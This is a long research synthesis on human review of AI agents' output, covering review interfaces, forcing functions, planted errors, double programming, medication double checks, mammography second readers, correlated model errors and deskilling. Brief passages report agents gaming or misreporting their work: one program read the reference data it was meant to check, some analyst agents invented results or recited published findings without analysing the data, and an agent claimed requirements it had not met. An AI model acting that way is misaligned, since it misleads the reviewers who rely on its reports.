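| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct judgments overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
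| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it can show a sensible sequence of steps even when one was done badly. The checklist made them consider whether the answer met each requirement. But each type of summary was used with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

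For the third study, the researchers combined the best features in a new interface. It listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked every item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the normal display. Half of the answers were wrong.

Accuracy was 77.1% (37 of 48 judgments) with the new interface and 72.9% (35 of 48) without it. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) in both cases, so the improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

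When participants did recognise a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but there were so few participants that the difference could be due to chance. Confidence rose most among those who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one.

Green tick marks may explain some of that false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so they ticked requirements that the agent wrongly believed it had met. A separate critic could set the ticks instead, but the researchers did not test this.

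In the earlier experiment in *From Review to Reuse*, a graph of an agent's steps roughly doubled the number of correct judgments, whereas the flowchart did worst in the Microsoft experiment. This may be because participants could inspect and rerun each step in the graph, so they could test the agent's work as well as read a clearer account of it. That explanation needs a direct test, because the two experiments also used different tasks and had 32 participants in total.

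### Judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was wrong a quarter of the time. The three designs had people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

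| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing functions made people better at resisting wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse than people who never saw a suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing function and 72% without. Answering first did not differ significantly from waiting or clicking, so the experiment doesn't specifically support making an independent judgment first.

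The designs that most reduced reliance on wrong suggestions were also the ones people liked least, so a firm that chose its review software by staff satisfaction might remove the features that helped most. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from these designs.

Later results on answering before seeing the AI's work are mixed. In the heart-sound study, answering first did not protect participants when the AI began to fail. Physicians with a customised GPT-4 scored slightly lower when they answered first than when they saw its analysis first. In the farm-cooperative trial, the agent had somewhat less influence on analysts who had already stated a preference, but those analysts had chosen when to speak, so speaking first may not explain the difference. Answering first probably helps most when the reviewer is good at the task and the AI is unreliable. When the AI is strong, answering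 first can lead the reviewer to defend an answer worse than the AI's.

A manager can't form a full view of a seven-hour report before opening it, but she can write down a few expectations. If she expects the north to bring in about 30% of sales and the report gives 18%, she has a reason to look for missing records. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to an AI's plan for a writing task, which is closer to the work of agents.

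Jarmak recommends putting the forced step at the moment of approval, and only where a careless approval would have serious consequences. She cites a study in which 20 programmers checked an AI's suggestions only lightly when they already knew what they wanted, but compared and revised them more when they were still exploring. She also recommends questions that a person can't answer with a tick, such as "How many sales records are missing from the spreadsheet?" instead of "Have you reviewed this report?" Reviewers also need time to answer. Jarmak describes a pathology experiment in which time pressure made the errors people adopted from an AI more severe, though not more frequent.

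### Pay, feedback and planted errors

Higher pay for correct answers makes people check more, at least in mazes. In one experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people 1 cent for some of the large mazes they solved correctly and 50 cents for others. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions at the higher rate, whether or not they could see its route. The evidence for higher pay is stronger than the evidence for most of the other remedies.

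These participants got a wrong suggestion on one maze in four, so checking often caught an error. An office reviewer whose agent is nearly always right would seldom catch one, so a bonus of the same size would have less effect.

Feedback might help by showing reviewers which errors they miss, but the evidence is indirect. In the reanalysis of 74 human–AI studies, feedback was associated with better results when participants also saw explanations. In the maze experiments, the researchers gave people feedback only during training, to keep their opinions of the AI stable afterwards, so those results can't show what feedback adds.

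Most reviewers get little feedback, because nobody knows which errors they missed. A firm could solve this by planting known mistakes in some drafts, telling the reviewer which ones she missed, and removing them all before the work goes out. Planted mistakes would also make errors common enough to be worth looking for. Researchers have mainly used them to measure or train reviewers, including CriticGPT, and there is little direct evidence that planted mistakes keep professionals alert.

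Planting known errors in the work lets a firm estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in a month's reports, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 9 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, she catches about 60% of both. The reports therefore contained about 15 real errors, of which about 6 remain. With only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be from about 39% to 78%, so the original number of real errors could plausibly be between 12 and 23.

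It is hard to plant errors that are as difficult to catch as natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble catching their planted bugs than bugs an earlier reviewer had already found in ChatGPT's code. But this comparison makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are, because it leaves out the ones everyone had missed. A firm that plants errors like those it has caught before also leaves out the kinds it has missed. Its reviewers may become very good at spotting wrong growth figures while still failing to notice that records with no region have been dropped.

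## When is it worth redoing the work independently?

A colleague needs about seven hours to redo the appliance maker's market report from the raw sales files, compared with an hour and a half to review it, but the agent's version can't influence the colleague's result. In the heart-sound experiment, people who answered first could still drop a correct answer when the AI disagreed. A replication keeps both answers on record, so if they differ, someone has to find out why.

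### The arithmetic of two workers

Suppose the agent and the colleague each get 10% of items wrong. If their errors are independent, both get the same item wrong 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Now suppose half of each one's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading column heading in the sales files. Both are then wrong on 5% of items because of the shared cause and on about another 0.3% by coincidence. That is about five times as often as before, although each still gets 10% of items wrong.

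Comparing the agent's result with the reviewer's exposes an error only if the two results differ, so if both make the same mistake, it goes unnoticed. The table assumes a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers always match.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.3% | 90% |
| They disagree | 18% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
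| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.8% | 10% |

A manager could easily misread these numbers, because the two workers agree most often when comparing their work is least useful. Independence matters even more for a sales total. Two people misled by the same heading will probably get the same wrong total, which rarely happens when they make unrelated mistakes.

An ordinary review can leave fewer errors than a replication with shared errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 4% of the items wrong, compared with 5.3% after a replication in which half of the errors are shared, and finishes in less than a quarter of the time. The replication figures depend on someone settling every disagreement correctly. If the errors are independent, that person has to investigate 18 of every 100 items.

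### Double programming in drug trials

Companies that test drugs have long done this kind of double work. One programmer turns raw patient data into the datasets and tables that support the trial's conclusions. A second programmer independently writes a program from the same specification, and software compares the two outputs. *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that this checking takes up 30–50% of all programming effort.

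Regulators do not require clinical trial analyses to be programmed a second time independently. The UK regulator also accepts methods such as reviewing the code and checking the output against the raw data, according to Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023) in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*. In their 2017 survey, 24 of 31 academic trials units used independent programming, mostly for the primary outcome, which is the main result a trial is designed to measure. Only 3 of the 24 had considered this choice in a formal risk assessment. Gamble and colleagues point out that always replicating the primary outcome can leave riskier work unreplicated, such as a complicated calculation that feeds into several other results.

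The second programmer is often less independent than the method requires. Finnemeyer and Phares explain in *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization* that she typically checks her results against the first programmer's. At worst, she reverse-engineers his output and copies his errors. Both programmers work from the same documents, so the same misunderstanding of the analysis plan can appear in both programs.

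More detailed instructions don't necessarily help. Randall and Coar (2020), in *Assessing Performance of Risk-based Testing*, warn that a vague specification produces many discrepancies that somebody has to resolve, while a very detailed one can lead two programmers to write nearly identical programs without asking whether the specification makes sense. Some of the discrepancies from a vague specification are useful because they show where the instructions can be read in two ways.

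There is little evidence on how many errors double programming misses. Zheng, in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, found no earlier research on its reliability and built a mathematical model. In the model, an error goes undetected when both programmers make it in the same step. If each gets 1% of the steps wrong independently, the comparison turns up about 200 discrepancies for every step that both get wrong. This ratio depends heavily on independence, which Zheng's formulas assume. If half of each programmer's errors had a shared cause, there would be one undetected error for every two discrepancies.

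Yan and Zhang, of the drug company Merck, propose using an AI as the second programmer. One copy of Claude writes the main program and another writes the check, with no access to the first copy's code or logs. They tested the checking half on public data from an Alzheimer's trial with 254 patients. Before writing any code, the agent listed how it would derive each variable and flagged 11 unclear points in the specification. On average, 97.1% to 100% of its values matched the validated data, depending on the dataset. The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes in which a person read the plans and resolved ambiguities. Programmers who know the data estimated that the same work takes three to five days by hand.

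That is a large saving, but the test measured how well the agent could reproduce correct data. Yan and Zhang planted no errors in a first program, so the result doesn't show how many the agent would catch. One of its programs also read the reference data it was supposed to check, to work out how to group small hospitals. An automatic code review caught this, and the proposed barrier between the two copies is meant to prevent it. Yan and Zhang also acknowledge that two copies of one model tend to misread a specification in the same way. A barrier can't prevent this, and they rely on the human programmer to catch the resulting errors.

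Other proposals use AI for validation. In November 2025, the statistical software company SAS announced that it was developing an agent with the testing company SGS to review trial code and correct mistakes. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) uses a language model to interpret differently worded tables and ordinary programs for the final numbers. This division probably helps independence too, because a program that adds up a column doesn't fail in the same way as a model that misreads the column's title.

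### Double checks of medication

In many hospitals, two nurses have to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook's group observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did more than nine in ten of these checks, but only 36 of those done (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse had given the other information that could influence her, for example by announcing the dose before asking for confirmation.

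These required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked voluntarily, although nurses who do so may be more careful in other ways. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have helped. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, also found too little evidence that double checking works better than single checking, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

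*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised simulation published in March 2026, directly tested independent checking. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs in which each nurse did a full check. The last column shows the detection rate expected if the two nurses in a pair missed errors independently.

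| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Expected with independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

For experienced nurses, a second check helped almost as much as it would if the two checks were independent. For less experienced nurses, it brought no significant improvement. The likely reason is social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share a task. The less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. Working separately is not enough if each person counts on the other to catch the mistakes. A colleague redoing the market report might also make less effort if she knows that an agent has already written it, so a manager might do well not to tell her.

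### Second readers of mammograms

Breast screening offers the best evidence on using AI to replace part of the duplicated work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to screening in which AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains.

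| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The results in the first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, or about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07, and its rate of false alarms was not significantly higher.

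Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round, are a better measure of what the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This ruled out the 20% increase that the trial was designed to test for, but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

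The radiologists in the AI group could see the AI's marks, so they were not strictly independent readers. A reader anchored by a good AI's marks still did at least as well as two people, which counts against treating independence as essential in every field. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of choosing which examinations got a second reader. The ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, was a cleaner test of an AI as the second reader. An AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the AI and the remaining radiologist together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%).

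Limiting second readings works only if the AI picks the right cases for them. In the comparison of AI versions, the older version gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45% of the interval cancers. MASAI's rule would have sent the other 55% of interval cancers to a single reader. Similarly, a firm that replicates only the reports its AI flags as doubtful would not replicate a wrong report that the AI had scored as reliable.

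### Can a second AI do the replication?

A second run of an agent costs far less than seven hours of a colleague's time. Its value depends on whether the two runs make different mistakes, which can't be assumed. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, but programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult cases.

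Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so at a higher rate. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. A firm that switches to more accurate models can expect fewer errors, but the models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

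In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A vote discards correct answers that only a minority of models gave, so a lawyer who looked up the law whenever the models disagreed could in principle do much better, although with 15 models she would have to look it up very often.

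Agreement between models from different companies is some evidence that they are right, even if they share some errors. In the earlier example, where half of the errors were shared, agreement raised the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 94%. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the errors were independent, raising the chance to 99%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore goes a little too far when it concludes, from a small test on 46 science questions, that such agreement is not in itself evidence that the models are right.

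Those tests used short questions. The closest comparison for whole analyses is *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026). It ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, the question that 73 human teams had answered so differently. Claude Code concluded that it does in 2 of 20 runs, Codex in 3 of 20, and the human teams in 8 of 72.

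The agents used more than one method. Alizadeh and colleagues compared each group's statistical models across 174 possible choices and measured how much the choices in one model overlapped with those in another.

| Pair of statistical models | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Both by human teams | about 45% |
| Both by Claude Code | about 45% |
| Both by Codex | 70% |
| One by each agent | 55% |
| Codex and a human team | 45% |
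| Claude Code and a human team | 38% |

By this measure, someone who already has an analysis from Claude Code would gain no variety by adding one from Codex, but would gain some by adding one from a person. The agents also made some of the same choices, such as rarely including Eastern European countries.

This looks more varied than the farm-cooperative task, where an unmodified agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The difference may come from what the researchers counted. Claude Code fitted about 53 statistical models per run, many of them as extra checks, but its main model usually combined two measures of immigration, which none of the sampled human teams did. So a run can try many alternatives and still base its main result on the same choice as the previous run.

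Shared instructions can also lead two agents to the same error. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, though its estimates hardly changed. A manager who gives two agents the same leading brief may get the same conclusion twice, and comparing only their numbers wouldn't reveal the problem.

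Repeated runs are good at exposing choices that nobody wrote down. Alizadeh and colleagues also had the agents reproduce the tables of an earlier paper on the same question. With the original code, both agents matched the tables exactly. Without it, Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1% of the results, though both agents usually got the direction and significance right. The mismatches arose partly because the paper didn't explain how it handled the number 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in the income data. The exercise also exposed an error in the published paper, where one result had two stars for statistical significance but should have had only one.

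Each run needs checking before it can count as a second opinion. In trial runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some agents invented their results. Others repeated the published findings about soccer referees from memory without analysing the data. In the main experiment, an AI auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 runs, including many in which the instructions had encouraged the agent to search for supporting evidence.

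A second AI is therefore more useful for raising doubts than for removing them. A firm can make it more independent by giving it the raw inputs and a separately written brief, and by withholding the first report. An AI critic, by contrast, needs to see the work to test it.

### Choosing how much to redo

For drug trials, Finnemeyer and Phares recommend full double programming where an error is both likely and serious, and lighter checks elsewhere. Gamble and colleagues also consider whether someone would notice the error. The medication studies suggest that a second check should be independent, since otherwise it may not be a real check.

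A reviewer should check whatever she can compare with a source, a total or a test. She should redo a part from the raw inputs when an error there could change the decision and she couldn't detect it in the finished work. Redoing the whole task makes sense when the stakes are high, the error could be anywhere, and someone is available who is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the market report has a 10% chance of a serious error and an hour of professional time costs $100. The company first validates the report, which catches 60% of serious errors. It then spends an hour redoing part of the work, which catches half of those that validation missed. Finally, it replicates the work, which takes seven hours plus two to settle the disagreements. Each step is worth its cost if a serious error would do more damage than the amount in the last column.

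| Step added | Cost | Chance of a serious error afterwards | Worthwhile if the damage exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | $150 | 4% | $2,500 |
| Partial redoing | $100 | 2% | $5,000 |
| Replication, independent errors | $900 | 0.2% | $50,000 |
| Replication, half of errors shared | $900 | 1.1% | $95,000 |

If the report is only for discussion at next week's sales meeting, validation is probably enough. The reviewer opens the trade association's page and corrects the growth figure. If the company will use the report to divide its advertising budget between regions, she should also count the records and rebuild the northern total from the sales files, which reveals the missing 560.

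A decision to open a southern warehouse for $2 million justifies redoing the whole analysis. The best person to do it is a colleague who knows the distributors and hasn't seen the report. She should get the raw files and the question "Where should we expand?", but not the agent's spreadsheet or its list of regions ranked by growth. If she ranks the regions by profit instead, the managers will see that they need to choose between the two measures. If nobody suitable is free, running a different agent a few times can test how easily the recommendation changes, but agreement between the runs isn't enough to confirm it.

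Redoing the work can't correct errors in the sales files. If the company doubts a distributor's figures, it would do better to spend an hour comparing a few months of those sales with its own shipping records.

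## What do reviewers learn from agent output, and which skills do they lose?

A reviewer is more likely to suspect that sales records are missing from the market report if she has built such a report herself and had to decide how to handle records with no region. People who know a subject well also recover better when a session with a coding agent goes wrong. Reviewers learned much of what they know by doing work that agents now do. If reviewing teaches people less than doing the work, today's reviewers may lose some of their skill, and their successors may never become good reviewers.

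### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that people lose skills when they supervise automation is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the operators of automated industrial plants, who were left to monitor the system and take over when it failed.

She argued that experienced operators lose skills they don't use. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly skilled operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet he has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. He also finds it harder to recall what he knows about the plant, because people recall best what they use often.

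New operators start without this skill. In Bainbridge's view, working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback on the results, and people retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Bainbridge also considered part of the monitoring job impossible. If a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which looked at case studies from three fields, concluded that such problems had persisted.

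Slower recall matters less to someone reviewing a finished report, because she has time to look things up. But she can't look up a problem that never occurs to her, so the argument about newcomers applies to her almost unchanged.

### Learning from a good example

Reviewers could learn from an agent's output in at least two ways. They can study good output as a worked example, and when they disagree with the agent, they have a reason to find out who is right. But if they accept the output without thinking, they learn in neither way. And if they never try the task themselves, they get no feedback on the mistakes they would have made.

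The best evidence that examples can be enough comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which gave 2,238 online participants a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

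People who had practised with AI typed far less during practice but wrote better letters in the test. The difference in quality was 0.38 standard deviations, so the average member of the AI group did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The gap was just as large a day later, but by then people who had practised alone did no better than those who had not practised, so practising alone was a weak comparison.

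In another experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, and weren't told that an AI had written it. They improved as much as people who practised with the tool. A good example from a colleague might have worked just as well.

Lira and colleagues also compared the tool with 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience and sent each participant a rewritten letter with comments. The AI group scored slightly higher in the later test, but the scores came from GPT-4o, which rated how well each letter followed the five principles the tool was built to apply. When people judged which letters deserved a job interview, the two groups did equally well. In the first experiment, human judges preferred the AI group's letters to those of people who had practised alone, but only by 54% to 50%.

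Cover letters may be unusually easy to learn from by example, because a reader can see short sentences and clear headings on the page. Lira and colleagues doubt that the result would carry over to maths or programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. A junior analyst could learn from the market report how to write a clear summary, but not that someone had to decide what to do with records that had no region.

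### What happened to professional Go players

Professional players of the board game Go have learned from AI to make better decisions. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions changed little until 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion. It rose substantially after that victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

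Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They looked only at the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice and found that these had improved too. Moves later in the game, when the board position was almost always new, had also improved, as had replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice.

Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs appeared, a game's first historically new move was on average clearly worse than other moves. Afterwards, most of that gap disappeared, which suggests that players had become better at judging unfamiliar moves.

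This comparison of two periods has no control group, so other changes in the game could have contributed. Still, the timing is striking after 66 fairly flat years. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that players benefit from observing the AI's reasoning.

Go professionals use AI in nearly ideal conditions for learning. They play their games unaided, so they keep practising, and can then use a program to see how each move changed their estimated chance of winning. An office reviewer usually reads the agent's report without having written one, and may never learn whether its recommendation was right.

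### Law students who checked an AI's work

A trial at the University of Minnesota came closer to professional review. Four law professors had about 100 second- and third-year students summarise a legal rule from five sources, and randomly assigned them to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or no AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students in the AI group were told to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask the AI follow-up questions.

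These students did better when they had to apply the rule to a client's case without AI, although the professors had expected them to do worse. They had also written much better summaries, and their later advantage disappeared when the professors adjusted for the quality of those summaries. Schwarcz concludes that the AI had helped the students understand the law.

The AI group may instead have done better because it had better notes. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students could consult their own summaries while they wrote about the client's case. Both groups also took a six-question test without their notes, which is a cleaner measure of understanding. AI use did no detectable harm on that test, a weaker result than an improvement but one that still contradicts the professors' prediction.

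At the end, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with AI. Weaker memos often improved, while some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students let the AI make precise wording vaguer. Part of the pattern could also be chance, since a memo that gets an unusually high grade tends to get a lower one next time. There was no comparison group that revised without AI.

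The trial took about three hours. Schwarcz says there are still no data on long-term skill, and he would be cautious about letting first-year students use AI before they have learned the basics.

### Developers who learned less

Anthropic's trial with software developers had the opposite result. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could produce the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

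The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. The group was not significantly faster either, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. This is probably because people without AI had to fix more of their own mistakes. They typically ran into three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group.

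Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
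| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Based on the published figures, the average without AI works out to roughly two thirds, so the first group seem to have learned about as much as they would have without the assistant. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, which suggests that thinking about the code mattered more than typing it.

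Shen and Tamkin assigned access to the assistant at random, so their trial shows that access reduced learning on average. But we can't conclude that using the assistant differently would raise someone's score, because participants chose how to use it, the group for each pattern of use was tiny, and the people who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

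More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience. They were told to work as fast as possible and had no need to use Trio again, so they may have cared less about learning it than a new employee would. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which need even less involvement from the user, but they did not test one.

Experiments with students and puzzles offer some support for the idea that how people use AI matters. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to AI raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%. A version that withheld solutions and prompted students to work through the problem raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. This is stronger evidence than the six patterns because the researchers changed the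 tool themselves.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked an AI for help did worse after losing access to it, while those who put in more independent effort gained more skill. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) similarly found that people did substantially better in a follow-up without AI if they had combined its help with sustained work on the task. In both studies, more capable or motivated people may have chosen to work harder.

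These results can be consistent with the cover letter results if people learn from an AI's output when it shows them what they need to know, or when they work to understand it. The law students had to check the AI's summary against the sources, while many of the developers could finish without understanding the code. But the experiments also differed in subject, test and participants, so this is only a plausible explanation.

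### Doctors who went back to working without AI

Most of these experiments are about people learning something new. Evidence that AI erodes existing skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination, so the doctor is searching with its help rather than reviewing finished work.

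*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

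The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one might expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

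A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
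| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Once the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it started, after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. So there was no sign that either group had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI.

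The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided detection fell, while the Norwegian study measured performance after AI was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A doctor used to having growths marked on her screen might search less actively on days without the AI, then readjust once she knows it won't return.

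The Norwegian study is also a weak test of whether experts lose skills. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for this group is also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors gained many months of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

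### Do the data bear Bainbridge out?

The evidence supports Bainbridge's worry about newcomers better than her worry about experts. Developers who relied on an assistant learned less about finding errors, though the trial lasted about an hour and covered only one library. Among experts, one disputed study found a loss of skill and one small study did not. Neither study followed people for years or tested professionals who had stopped doing the work altogether, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

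Her claim that useful knowledge develops only through use looks too strong for some tasks. People wrote better cover letters after only seeing a good one, though they had just had a lesson and were tested almost immediately. The Go players fit her account better because they kept playing.

None of these studies followed people who spent months reviewing an agent's finished work, so they can't settle whether Mitchell and colleagues are right to extend her worry to people who oversee AI agents.

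### Training the next reviewers

Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing simple work that a senior colleague then corrected. When an agent does that work, the firm saves money immediately but may lack good reviewers in ten years. A firm also has a reason to let others pay for the training, because a junior analyst can leave for a competitor once she is useful.

*Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) argues that AI disrupts three ways young lawyers gain expertise: drafting documents, following connections between sources during research, and learning how confident to be when the law is uncertain. The third may be the hardest to replace. A junior lawyer who spends two days looking for a clear precedent without finding one learns that the law is unsettled, but may not learn this from a confidently worded memo that arrives in five minutes.

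In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, some junior participants feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without AI. A more senior recruiter said his team had ranked candidates badly because it used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it. Interviews like these can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

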